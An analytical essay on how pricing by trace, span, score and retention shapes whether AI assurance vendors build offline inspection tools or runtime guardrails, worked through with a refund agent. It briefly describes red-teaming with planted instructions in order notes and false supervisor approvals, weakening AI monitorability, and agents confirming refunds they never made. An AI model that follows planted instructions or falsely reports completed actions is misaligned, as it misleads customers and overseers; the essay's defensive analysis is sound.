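# How business models shape which AI assurance tools get built

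## Offline inspection, runtime control and the firms that sell them

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The term comes from accountancy, and much of what assurance firms deliver still resembles what accountants produce, such as test results, grades, logs and reports. Many vendors now stretch the term to cover software that sits between an AI system and the outside world and can block the system's actions.

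Some AI assurance companies charge for each unit of data or each check, while others charge for their experts' time. These differences could affect which tools they build. The market may produce plenty of tools that inspect AI systems but too few that restrain them. Judging whether it does requires a clear way to tell the two kinds apart, which is easiest to find by looking at a single case.

### One refund agent, six tools

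Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service and lets it issue refunds. An agent here is a language model that calls tools, such as an order database and a payment system, one after another until a task is done. This agent handles 1 million tasks a month, or about 23 a minute. Each task takes 10 steps, such as reading the message, looking up the order, checking the returns policy and calling the refund tool, so the agent takes 10 million steps a month. If it refunds too much in one task out of 10,000, say $400 on an order that qualifies for $40, the shop makes 100 wrong refunds a month. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* includes refunds among the jobs that agents now perform in production.

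Before launch, the shop will probably run a pre-release evaluation, a set of test tasks with a rule for grading each result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a frustrated customer who wants a refund. Its graders check that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, and that the refund went through. A person, a fixed rule or another model can score each result. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. If the shop's error occurs at random, 50 trials have about a 0.5% chance of producing it even once. Tasks drawn from past failures are more likely to reveal an error, but only if somebody has already noticed it.

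Larger tests are more likely to encounter the shop's error. *Why not just ship it*, from Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, describes replaying a few thousand past conversations through the current and proposed versions of the company's software. With 3,000 conversations, the chance of encountering the error rises to about 26%. Such a test involves no live customers, so there is no live refund to stop.

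Red-teaming tests the agent with a hostile customer instead of an ordinary one. A person or a program plays the customer and insists that a supervisor has already approved the $400, or plants an instruction in the order notes. The shop gets a list of the attacks that worked, but it still has to fix the agent. The list may not include wrong refunds that the agent would make without being attacked.

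An audit covers more than the software. Outside reviewers might sample past refunds and find out who set the refund limit and who has permission to change it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of third-party verification for developers of the most capable models, ranging from audits over a fixed period to continuous checking. Continuous checking would reveal the shop's errors sooner, but it would not block a payment. For *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of UK regulators, interviewed firms that do this work. Many of them offer fixes for the weaknesses they find, but the client remains responsible for putting the fixes in place. An audit might therefore lead the shop to tighten its limit next quarter, long after it has paid out the $400.

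Once the agent is live, the shop can record what it does in production so that people can search, measure and debug it, a practice called observability. A trace records one whole task and a span records one step within it, so the shop accumulates 1 million traces and 10 million spans a month. These include all 100 wrong refunds, but finding them can be hard because a conversation can look fine when the transaction behind it is not. Banerjee imagines an agent that confirms a refund to a satisfied customer without having called the refund tool. The monitoring shows no obvious error, and the invoice stays open. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript of a task from its outcome, meaning the actual state of the database afterwards. A log that holds only the conversation will not reveal this kind of failure.

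Live scoring, which vendors call online evaluation, adds grades to that stream. A person, a rule or a model grades production traffic after the response has gone out. At Fin, language models keep scoring samples of live conversations, and people keep reading some of them. If the shop scored 1% of its traffic, it would grade 10,000 tasks a month and could expect to include one of the 100 wrong refunds. Scoring everything would cover all 100, and a good grader might flag most of them, but only after the refunds had been paid.

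The last of the six tools, the guardrail, is the only one that acts before the money leaves the shop's account. A guardrail is a product or component that checks a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells one, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses refunds as an example. The sample rule, written in a policy language called Cedar, lets only a user named John process refunds and caps the amount at $500. When the agent calls the refund tool, a gateway first checks the call against the shop's policies, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. The gateway allows the call only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

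That rule would not have stopped this refund, because $400 is under the cap. Lowering the cap to $100 would catch it, but would also block every legitimate refund above $100. Each of those would be a false positive, meaning a harmless action that a check flags as harmful. A rule that compared the refund with the value of the order would do better, provided the order value reaches the gateway. AWS's own sample would also produce a false positive. Its stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500.

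### Where the line falls

Pre-release evaluation, red-teaming, audit, observability and live scoring are all forms of offline inspection. They run outside the path of a live request, before release or after the event, and produce evidence but cannot stop an action. Guardrails are runtime controls that check a live request in its path and can block, change or pause an action before it takes effect.

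Whether a tool is used before or after launch is a poor way to separate offline inspection from runtime control. Observability and live scoring run continuously in production without blocking anything. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a catalogue from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), marks all eight of its listed techniques as usable in "live operation and monitoring", including certification and compliance audits. Sorting tools by timing would therefore group certification with controls that block payments.

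Separating inspection from runtime control by whether a tool can stop an action also produces awkward cases. Suppose a shop's agent pays refunds within a second or two, and a person reads an alert about one of them within a minute. By then the refund has been paid and the agent has started about 23 more tasks. The person can switch the agent off and spare later customers, which is valuable, but the tool itself has only supplied evidence. If the shop instead holds every refund for an hour before paying, the same alert can lead to a cancelled payment, but the runtime control is the hold, not the alert. In *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem*, the consulting firm Deloitte credits observability with allowing institutions to "intervene rapidly" when agents go astray. Such an intervention is control only if the action is held until someone can intervene.

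A test that blocks a software release is harder to classify as inspection or control. In 2024 Fin gave its agent the full history of each conversation instead of a summary. A language model that Fin uses to detect unsupported statements then flagged a sharp increase in them. With more context, the agent had begun to confirm refunds that it had no means of making. Fin blocked the release and spent about two months reworking the change. Blocking one release may prevent more false confirmations than a guardrail would catch one at a time, so someone who cares only about preventing harm could reasonably classify the release test as control.

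The detector counts as inspection here because Fin's staff used it to decide to stop a version of the software, and no customer's request was waiting for the result. That difference matters for a study of business models because a mistaken release test delays some engineers, whereas a mistaken live check turns away a customer. The same detector would be a guardrail if each answer had to pass it before being sent.

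The reverse happens when a buyer installs a guardrail and leaves it in monitor mode, where it records or alerts but doesn't block. At AWS, every policy is either active or log-only. The policy engine evaluates both kinds against the same request, but log-only results go into traces and metrics and never affect the decision. A log-only cap of $100 would flag the $400 refund and let it go through, so the shop would be using a runtime control for inspection. AWS makes active the default, so customers have to choose log-only, but guardrail sales will still overstate the amount of blocking to the extent that they do.

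### The sellers

Evaluation platforms sell software that stores test cases, runs an agent against them and keeps the scores, often with live scoring as well. Observability vendors sell tools for recording and searching production data, commonly as an extension of the monitoring they already provided for ordinary software. These two businesses overlap heavily, and they overlap almost as much with runtime control. Cisco has bought Galileo, an evaluation and observability company, and Cisco's subsidiary Splunk now offers the product as Splunk Agent Observability. Splunk advertises that it can evaluate agents, track their costs and apply guardrails to their actions in real time across all traffic.

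Security vendors treat the refund agent as a system to attack and defend. Perspective Economics' *AI and Software Cyber Security Market Analysis* identifies suppliers in the UK that include large companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which have added protection for AI to their existing products, and small specialists such as Mindgard, which automates red-teaming. Security vendors' products and services range from attack tests to guardrails, so customers can buy inspection, control or both.

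Audit and consulting firms mostly sell expert judgement. The organisation being audited often chooses and pays its auditor, which is known as the auditee-pays model. Deloitte expects outside assurers to do less testing themselves and more checking of the client's arrangements, including whether guardrails "have been implemented correctly" and whether logs are complete. The client or its software supplier would then operate the guardrails, and Deloitte would inspect them.

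Cloud and model providers have an advantage because the requests already run through their systems. An AI gateway is software through which an organisation routes its calls to AI models, and it can log, limit or block them. AWS's gateway does a similar job for the calls an agent makes to its tools. AWS made the control described above widely available in March (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). By June the same gateway could also enforce the results of Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content filters, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). AWS logs each of these evaluations for auditing, so its runtime control also produces material for inspection.

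### What the UK definition counts

Governments have started to measure this market, and the result depends heavily on how they define assurance. DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. For the refund agent, measuring would mean gathering data on how often it pays the right amount. Evaluating would mean comparing that figure with a benchmark or a regulator's guideline, and communicating would mean putting the answer in a report, a dashboard or eventually a certificate. DSIT gives six examples of assurance mechanisms, none of which would block a payment: risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its requirements.

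DSIT's market survey later that year, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), divided what suppliers sell into advisory and procedural services, such as consulting, training and help setting up the right processes, and technical tools for assessing AI systems. Pre-release evaluations and live scoring clearly belong in the second group. A guardrail fits poorly there because it is built to allow or block individual requests, and any assessment of the agent as a whole is incidental.

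The exclusion is open to challenge, because the web page that introduces DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* adds a fourth verb, "mitigate", and a tool that refuses a bad refund mitigates a risk. The extra verb does not seem to have caught on. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) returned to the original three, and the industry association techUK uses the same three in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Practice may be narrower still. In Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, assurers report that most of their work takes place before deployment and that monitoring afterwards is the service clients request least.

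Other definitions are broader. *Assuring growth* (2024), from the British think tank the Social Market Foundation, counts solutions for alignment and security alongside auditing, so its definition could include guardrails. Providers told the DRCF that there is no universally agreed definition.

Runtime control appears in official figures under cyber security rather than assurance. DSIT commissioned Perspective Economics to count firms selling "cyber security for AI", and the products it found included guardrails. The consultancy noted that earlier assurance research had focused on broad terms such as AI assurance, AI governance and responsible AI, while its own covered the security of AI in use. It found 66 firms, compared with 524 in DSIT's assurance survey.

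Comparing those two numbers is a poor way to judge whether the market has neglected control. The 66 include red-teaming companies and consultancies, which do inspection. The 524 include 225 AI developers, some of which may well sell guardrails along with their tests. A company that sells only guardrails could be missing from the assurance count altogether, because neither of DSIT's product groups has an obvious place for it, so the count leans towards inspection regardless of firms' incentives.

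## What it would mean for the market to be biased

A market for AI assurance is biased if the mix of tools on sale differs from the mix buyers would choose if they could judge each tool's quality and bore the full cost of failures. A market that sells more inspection than runtime control is not necessarily biased, because inspection may be cheaper or do more good. Official counts of assurance firms cannot show that the market is skewed towards inspection, because the way they define assurance skews the counts in that direction.

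The refund shop's 100 wrong refunds a month cost it $360 each, or $36,000 in all. If the best possible guardrail would cost the shop $50,000 a month in fees and lost customers, a fully informed shop would turn it down and search its logs instead. A market that offered the shop only log-searching software would then be unbiased. But if a good guardrail would cost $10,000, and the shop refuses to pay because it cannot tell it from a useless one at the same price, then nobody has much reason to build the good one, and the market is biased.

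A shop that judged every tool perfectly could still buy too little control. The shop loses money when its agent pays out too much, but the customer bears most of the loss when the agent refuses a refund the customer is owed. A check that held such refusals for a person to review might be worth far more to customers than to the shop.

Nobody can observe what perfectly informed buyers would choose, so evidence of bias has to be indirect. Their choice would also shift as models change. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests showed signs that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If so, logs and any guardrail that depends on reading a model's reasoning would become less useful, while a fixed cap on refunds would remain as useful as before.

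### The argument and the seller's sums

The argument that business models bias the market runs as follows:

1. Inspection earns sellers more than runtime control does, or exposes them to less.
2. Sellers build what pays.
3. Buyers do not correct for this.
4. So the market builds too little runtime control.

A simple expression for the seller's monthly profit on a tool helps to test the first premise:

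profit = (price × volume) − serving cost − support cost − expected liability

Volume is the number of units the seller bills for, such as spans, checks or days of an expert's time. Serving cost covers computing, storage and staff. Support cost covers helping customers when the tool malfunctions. Expected liability is the chance of a successful claim against the seller multiplied by the size of the claim.

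As an invented example of how the terms interact, suppose a logging tool and a guardrail each bring in $10,000 a month from the refund shop. The logging tool costs $2,000 to serve and $1,000 to support, and it brings no lawsuits, so the seller keeps $7,000. The guardrail costs $3,000 to serve, because it has to answer before the customer gives up, and $3,000 to support, because the shop calls whenever it blocks a legitimate refund. It also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of a $1 million claim, which adds an expected cost of $1,000. The seller keeps $3,000 on average.

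Different terms probably matter most to different sellers. For evaluation platforms and observability vendors, it should be volume, since the shop's agent produces 10 million spans a month whether or not anything goes wrong. Support cost and liability matter more to a security vendor with a guardrail in blocking mode, because the guardrail's mistakes turn away paying customers. Audit firms sell the time of scarce experts, which limits their volume, and they sign opinions that others may later rely on. Cloud providers already handle the requests, so adding a check may cost them little, and they may care less about what the check earns than about how much computing the customer buys alongside it.

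### Objections to the first two premises

The invented figures assume that both tools sell for the same amount, but there is no obvious reason why they should. A log helps the shop find wrong refunds after it has paid them. A guardrail that stopped even half of them would save $18,000 a month, so the shop could pay $14,000 for it and still be $4,000 better off. At that price the seller would make the same $7,000 as it does on logging. Control may also sell in greater volume, because a guardrail has to check every refund the agent attempts, while live scoring can use a small sample.

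Control tools can also benefit their provider beyond the price customers pay for them. Microsoft Passport, for example, let people log in to many websites with one account. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that the login function mattered less to Microsoft than being in the path of transactions at every participating site, where it could gather data on shopping habits, and tying those sites to its software. An AI gateway similarly sits between an organisation and its models, so a provider might reasonably give away the blocking function to get access to the traffic.

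The second premise sounds close to a truism, but it supports the conclusion only if control loses money outright, or if engineers and investment are so scarce that inspection uses them up. Otherwise, less profitable products still get built. In the invented example, the guardrail makes $3,000 a month, and a firm that cannot compete in logging should be glad to have it. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* quotes Conrad Stosz of the research lab Transluce as saying that companies "respond very quickly to incentives", although he was talking about the firms that build AI systems, not those that check them.

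### Why buyers might not correct the market

Buyers who wanted more control could offer to pay more for it, and sellers would respond by supplying it. The third premise therefore requires some market failure that prevents this. The best-known candidate comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which is about used cars.

In Akerlof's model, owners hold cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers can see only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price *p* of up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 3/2 × *p*/2, or three-quarters of *p*, and refuses to pay *p*. Lowering the price drives out the better cars, which lowers the average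 quality, so buyers still refuse. Above 2, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so no car sells at any price.

Anderson applied a milder version of this argument to security products. If 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000, buyers who can't tell them apart start by offering $2,000. Owners of good cars withdraw, buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. A later paper by Anderson and Tyler Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), argues that developers get no reward for strengthening their code because most users can't tell good security from bad.

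The lemons argument alone predicts a smaller market of lower quality, and it applies to logs and audits as much as to guardrails. It predicts a bias towards inspection only if buyers find control harder to judge. There is some reason to think they do, since a month without wrong refunds might mean that the guardrail worked or that the agent made no errors. People outside the buyer's organisation know even less. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see whether their clients actually have the risk controls they claim.

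On the other hand, a guardrail that blocks legitimate refunds angers customers the same day, while a client may not discover for years that an audit was poor. Most of the evidence of low quality in the AI assurance market concerns tools for assessment and governance. DSIT warned in its market survey that the UK has no infrastructure for checking whether assurance tools work, and cited a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics. RAIUK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025) notes that the OECD has catalogued over 1,000 toolkits and frameworks for trustworthy AI without assessing whether they work. If anything, these findings suggest a lemons problem in inspection.

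It is also easier for buyers to tell whether a tool works when the failures it should prevent are frequent. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which people choose among AI systems of hidden quality, and some participants can learn about that quality only from repeated trials. The refund shop has 100 errors a month, so it could try a guardrail for a few weeks and count the errors that remain, but a hospital that wants to prevent one fatal error in a decade could not test a tool this way.

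Akerlof himself raised the main objection to the third premise when he noted that institutions develop to deal with hidden quality. Sellers offer guarantees, brands give customers a way to retaliate against poor quality, and licences show that a practitioner has reached some standard. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, expects reputation to help too. In a passage reported in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, it suggests that companies may adopt assurance voluntarily to protect their reputations and gain an advantage over competitors.

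These remedies suit guardrails less well than cars. A guarantee moves risk from buyer to seller, so a guardrail vendor that offered one would increase its expected liability and need to charge more to cover it. Brands may help less than Akerlof hoped. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big suppliers, because nobody gets fired for it. That would favour large cloud providers, but whether it favoured inspection or control would depend on what they chose to sell.

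### When somebody else pays for the failure

Good information does not help if the buyer has little to lose. Anderson's central claim was that security fails when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. His first example was fraud at cash machines. In the US, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security.

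He also borrowed a comparison from the economist Hal Varian. A computer user might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop that machine from being used to attack Amazon. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* describes a similar gap in AI, with a major mismatch between those who build AI systems and those who bear the consequences when they fail.

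Such gaps reduce demand for inspection as well as control, but two factors could favor inspection. The first is the burden on developers. Anderson attributed the weak security of early Windows to Microsoft's need to attract application developers, since compulsory security would have made their work harder and so made the platform less valuable. A check that blocks an agent's tool calls also makes work harder for the people who build the agent, while a log mostly doesn't. The second factor is reputation. The economic analysis in DSIT's survey suggested that most users of assurance want to reduce risks to their reputation, and a clean test report may protect a company's name whether or not the system is safe. However, preventing an incident also protects the company's name, so a company that expects its failures to become public should want the control.

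For DSIT's survey, the consultancy Frontier Economics looked for market failures in the UK and concluded that supply and demand were below their potential. Its *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists four barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty in the AI market and coordination failure.

Both buyers and sellers of AI assurance lack information. DSIT found that developers know far more about their models than outside assurers do, and that outsiders need access to build suitable tools. This may hold back inspection tools more than control tools, because a control such as a refund cap works without knowing how the model was trained. One company's assurance can also benefit others who don't pay for it, for instance by making the public more willing to use AI. This positive externality reduces spending on every kind of tool.

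Uncertainty probably favours inspection a little. In DSIT's survey, 43% of firms felt they had a limited understanding of AI regulation in the UK and abroad, and a firm that doesn't know what rules are coming may prefer to collect evidence before it restricts anything. Coordination fails when everyone waits for common terms and standards that nobody has enough reason to produce alone. This failure could slow the sale of guardrails, which have to fit into each buyer's system, but auditors need standards too. The four barriers explain well why the market is small, but they are a much weaker explanation of why it would be biased.

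### Control that nobody sells

Even if all three premises held, the conclusion could be false, because buyers can build their own controls. A programmer at the refund shop could write a cap into the payment system in an afternoon. Since no vendor would record a sale, a market survey would wrongly count the shop as having no guardrail.

AI developers do this on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists offline monitoring and blocking interventions for the company's internal use of its models. The blocking interventions include sandboxes that limit what a model can reach and classifiers that can stop an action. Neither the monitoring nor the blocking involves a sale when Anthropic provides it for itself. Control products could therefore be scarce even if there is a reasonable amount of control, at least among organisations with good engineers. Smaller buyers would have to rely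 on what the market offers.

### Four rival explanations

The cleanest test of the business-model explanation would be to find a seller that changed how it charged while its technology and customers stayed the same. If that seller then built more control, the change in how it charged would be the likely cause. Without such a case, we have to compare the business-model explanation with four others, each of which makes some distinct predictions.

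Control may be harder to build. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls AI monitoring a challenging technical problem and says that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood. If people cannot rely on a monitor to raise an alert, it is poorly suited to blocking live work. If difficulty explains the mix of tools, control should appear first where the judgement is easy, such as comparing a refund with the value of an order, and much later where a check has to decide whether a long plan is sensible. Companies that build tools only for themselves should show the same pattern. If business models explain the mix, sellers with the same technology but different ways of charging should build different things.

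A second possibility is that the market is young. Pratt attributes low demand for outside assurance to an immature ecosystem, and 52% of those at the workshop Pratt describes named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. If so, control should grow as standards and awareness do, even if prices and contracts stay the same, whereas a gap caused by business models should persist as the market grows. The immaturity explanation is hard to refute without a date by which the market should have matured.

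Buyers may also prefer inspection. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that regulation, liability or market expectations drive demand for independent assurance, and a regulator or customer may be satisfied with a report. If this explanation is right, guardrails will be easy to find, and many buyers will leave them off or in monitor mode. If business models are the cause, we should find buyers who ask for blocking and cannot get it at a reasonable price. Pratt reports low demand for post-deployment monitoring, but this is weak evidence about demand for control, since most such monitoring is inspection.

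Preference and bias can also overlap. In DSIT's survey, 98% of respondents were familiar with risk assessments, but only 35% were familiar with red-teaming. People rarely ask for what they have not heard of. A preference that would disappear with better information counts as bias under the definition above, so only an informed preference is an alternative explanation to bias.

Finally, the apparent lean may come from how assurance is defined. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* defines it as narrowly as DSIT does, so it also leaves out tools whose main job is to block. If that is the whole explanation, the gap should close once a count includes the guardrails that security vendors and cloud providers sell under other names. At least one of the other explanations must account for any gap that remains.

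## What evaluation and observability platforms charge for

If business models push evaluation and observability vendors towards inspection, they most likely do so by tying revenue to volume. How much a vendor earns from the refund agent's 10 million steps a month depends on the unit it bills for. Five well-known vendors publish their prices, and each bills for a different unit.

### Five ways to count the same work

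LangSmith, a platform from the software company LangChain, charges per user and per trace. LangChain's *Pricing* lists the Plus plan at $39 a month for each user, with 10,000 traces included. A refund task counts as one trace however many steps it takes. According to a comparison that LangChain's competitor Langfuse checked in November 2026, each further trace costs $0.005, plus $0.0025 to keep it beyond the standard 14 days. *LangSmith pricing at a glance (June 2026)*, a guide from another competitor, Inference.net, listed half the $0.005 price for a standard trace. LangChain may have doubled the price in between, and the calculations below use the newer figure.

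The buyer's programmers decide where a trace begins. If the refund shop started a new trace with every customer message, and each customer sent three messages, it would pay for 3 million traces instead of 1 million.

Langfuse charges by the unit, which its *Pricing* page defines as one trace, step or score. A 10-step refund task therefore uses 11 units, or 12 if it is scored. The Pro plan costs $199 a month and includes 100,000 units. Each additional 100,000 units costs $8, falling in stages to $6 for customers who send more than 50 million units.

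Braintrust charges for data and scores. Its Pro plan costs $249 a month and includes 5 GB of data and 50,000 scores (*Predictable pricing. Designed to scale*). Extra data costs $3 per GB, and extra scores cost $1.50 per 1,000, whether a language model or a few lines of code produced them.

Arize AX charges for spans and data. Arize's *Pricing* lists 50,000 spans and 10 GB for $50 a month, with unlimited evaluations. In July 2026 Arize charged $0.0008 for each additional span and $3 for each additional GB.

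Datadog, which has long sold monitoring for ordinary software, charges for AI monitoring only by the number of calls to a language model. Datadog's *Pricing* lists a starting price of $160 a month for 100,000 calls on an annual contract, plus $3.50 for each additional 10,000 calls. When the refund agent looks up an order in a database, Datadog records the step at no charge.

Vendors' comparisons of each other need checking. The Inference.net guide claims that because its own product bills by the span, "a verbose agent doesn't change your unit economics". That would be true of billing by the trace, not by the span. An agent that took 20 steps per task instead of 10 would double its spans, and so raise a per-span bill, but leave its traces unchanged. Arize's *AI observability pricing* explains the difference correctly.

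### The refund agent's bill

To compare the five price lists, suppose that each step produces a 10 KB record, for a total of 100 GB a month. Four of the 10 steps call a language model, five employees use the platform, and each score takes one run of a language model acting as a judge. The shop could log everything and score nothing, or it could log everything and also score 5% of tasks, every task, or every step.

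| Monthly charge | Logging only | Scoring 5% of tasks | Scoring every task | Scoring every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braintrust Pro | $534 | $534 | $1,959 | $15,459 |
| Langfuse Pro | $966 | $969 | $1,031 | $1,616 |
| Datadog Pro | $1,525 | $1,543 | $1,875 | $5,025 |
| LangSmith Plus | $5,145 | $5,270 | $7,645 | $7,645 |
| Arize AX Pro | $8,280 | $8,280 | $8,280 | $8,280 |
| Judge model at $0.015 a run | $0 | $750 | $15,000 | $150,000 |

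The first column varies about fifteenfold for identical work, but it is a poor guide to which platform is cheapest. The plans keep data for different periods, from 14 days at LangSmith to three years at Langfuse. The order also depends on assumptions such as how much data each step leaves. If that were more than about 24 KB, as it easily could be when an agent rereads a long conversation, Langfuse would be cheaper than Braintrust for logging. Large customers negotiate their prices anyway. AWS's online marketplace lists Braintrust's enterprise licence at $250,000 a year, plus charges for data and scores.

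The Datadog figures include the judge's calls to a model, because Datadog's *Agent Observability* counts them like any others. The other figures leave out records of the judge's own runs, so they may be too low. Langfuse, for example, counts the traces and steps that its evaluation features create. If each judge run created one trace and one step, scoring every step would add $1,950 to the Langfuse bill instead of $650.

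LangSmith's cost is more uncertain because its definition of a trace includes evaluator runs. If LangChain billed each of those runs as a trace, scoring every step would cost another $50,000 a month. Langfuse's comparison of the two products omits this charge, even though including it would have favored Langfuse, so the figure without it is probably closer to the actual cost.

### When a charge per score leads to sampling

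The AI judge that scores tasks can cost far more than the platform that records the scores. LangChain charges $0.015 a run for a ready-made judge that checks for signs of error. At that price, scoring a million tasks a month costs $15,000, about ten times what Braintrust would charge to record the scores. A judge that used a smaller model could cost less than the platform. Processing 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) at $0.25 per million would cost $0.0005 a run, a third of Braintrust's fee.

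The shop should score every task only if doing so recovers more money than it costs. One task in 10,000 ends in a wrong refund, so even a perfect judge needs 10,000 scores on average to find one. Those scores cost $150 at LangChain's price for a judge, plus $15 in Braintrust fees once the shop has used up its free scores. By the time the judge finds the wrong refund, the shop has overpaid by $360. Scoring every task is worthwhile if the shop can usually get back half of that ($180), but not if it can get back only a third ($120). Braintrust's fee changes the decision only if the shop can recover between $150 and $165.

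The fee matters more when the check is cheap. A fixed rule that compares each refund with the value of the order costs almost nothing to run, so the $15 in fees is nearly the whole cost of finding an error. Running rules at every step would raise the fees to $150 per error. A shop that recovers $120 per error would check every task but not every step, though without the fee it might well check every step too. Per-score fees therefore encourage sampling mostly when customers want to run many cheap checks.

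Arize makes the stronger claim that when each score carries a fee, teams decide whether each one is worth buying, so they grade the work they already suspect and skip the work that looks fine, where agents often fail. Arize has a commercial reason to argue this, because it doesn't charge per score. But it does charge per span, at more than ten times what Langfuse charges for most units at this volume, and by the same reasoning its customers would log fewer steps.

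Sampling can also make sense when scoring is free. Braintrust's free allowance of 50,000 scores covers 5% of the shop's tasks. A fault that affected one task in 100 would appear about 500 times in that sample, enough for engineers to study. A sample is much worse at finding rare faults, since it would include only about five of the 100 wrong refunds.

### What a blocked task costs the vendor

In the simplest version of the business-model argument, a vendor paid by volume loses money when a guardrail stops an agent early. If a guardrail stops 2% of the refund agent's tasks at step 3, those 20,000 tasks each skip seven steps, which removes 140,000 of the 10 million spans, or 1.4% of the volume.

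Blocking 20,000 tasks would cost Arize about $116 a month in revenue. Datadog would lose around $20, Langfuse $9 and Braintrust $4. LangSmith would lose nothing, because a stopped task still counts as a trace. These figures overstate the effect of a good guardrail, since only 100 tasks were leading to wrong refunds. If the guardrail stopped only those, Arize would lose less than a dollar.

A guardrail also creates records. If the shop logged one check per task as an extra span, the checks would add a million spans, while the blocks would remove 140,000. Arize would earn about $800 more from the checks, roughly seven times what it lost from the blocks. Vendors that bill by the span should therefore benefit from more guardrails, as long as the guardrails log their decisions.

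The direct loss could be larger if agents get stuck in loops. Suppose one task in 1,000 ran to 1,000 steps before somebody stopped it. Those runaway tasks would add almost a million steps a month, and a cap of 20 steps per task would remove about 9% of the total volume. A vendor that bills by the span could therefore lose revenue from such a cap. LangSmith would lose much less because it accepts up to 25,000 steps in a single trace.

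An indirect loss seems more plausible than either of these. If a guardrail blocked so many legitimate refunds that the shop handed a tenth of its tasks back to human staff, every vendor would lose about a tenth of its volume. But if the guardrail worked well, the shop might give the agent more to do, and the vendor would gain. Billing by volume therefore gives the vendor a reason to want a good guardrail.

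### Charges for keeping and reading records

Retention fees give vendors a more specific reason to build inspection tools. When a customer sets up live scoring, LangSmith moves every scored trace to its longer retention period, now up to 180 days, unless the customer switches this off. If the refund shop left it on and scored every task, it would pay $2,500 a month for retention, a third of its LangSmith bill.

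LangChain defends the default by saying that scored traces are more interesting, so customers should want to keep them, and that it wants the price of traces that nobody uses to be "an order of magnitude lower". But at the prices Langfuse reports, a scored trace costs only 1.5 times as much as an unscored one. Whatever its reasons, LangChain earns more when its customers score more traces, so it has a reason to make scoring easy.

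The other vendors charge for stored data in different ways. Braintrust charges $0.50 per GB a month after the first 30 days, so keeping everything for 180 days would cost the refund shop about $250 a month. Datadog lists 90 days of retention at $9 per 10,000 calls. Pydantic, a competitor, quotes a price for 30 days that implies Datadog's listed rates include the ordinary $5 charge. If so, keeping data for 90 days would add about $1,600 a month to the shop's bill, roughly doubling it.

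Langfuse charges more for access to older data. Customers on its $29 plan can see only the last 90 days, but Langfuse keeps the older data and shows it again if they upgrade to the $199 plan, so the extra charge has little to do with storage costs.

Vendors also charge for tools and access for reading records. Langfuse allows 20 alerts on its $29 plan and 50 on the next plan up, and Braintrust offers custom charts only to paying customers. LangSmith charges $39 a month for each additional user, including a manager who only views dashboards.

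The largest of these charges may be for software that reads traces automatically. LangSmith Engine goes through a customer's traces every six hours, groups the failures it finds and proposes fixes. Each run costs roughly $7 to $45, so a month of scheduled runs costs $840 to $5,400. At the upper end, the refund shop would pay more for Engine than the $4,950 it pays to record its traces.

Vendors may benefit from customers' records even when they don't charge for them. Langfuse reports that, from December 1, 2026, LangChain may train models on traces from self-serve customers who don't opt out. LangChain says on its pricing page that LangSmith does not use customers' data for training, so either the policy has changed or Langfuse has misread it.

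These charges give vendors no reason to avoid blocking. A blocked refund is at least as interesting as a paid one, so a shop would presumably want to keep and study its trace too. But if engineers are scarce, the charges affect what vendors build first. A better judge or search tool leads directly to revenue from scores, retention and upgrades, while none of the five price lists includes a refund cap.

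### Control that customers pay for by use

Some of these vendors have built controls anyway, and they use them to bring in traffic. LangSmith has a gateway that can limit spending and request rates and remove personal data from requests. LangChain includes these controls in its plans and charges for the model calls that pass through. Langfuse has a gateway in public beta with access controls. Both gateways record their traffic as traces in the vendor's own product, and the vendor charges for those traces as usual. The controls mostly concern cost, access and leaked data, so they would not stop an excessive refund.

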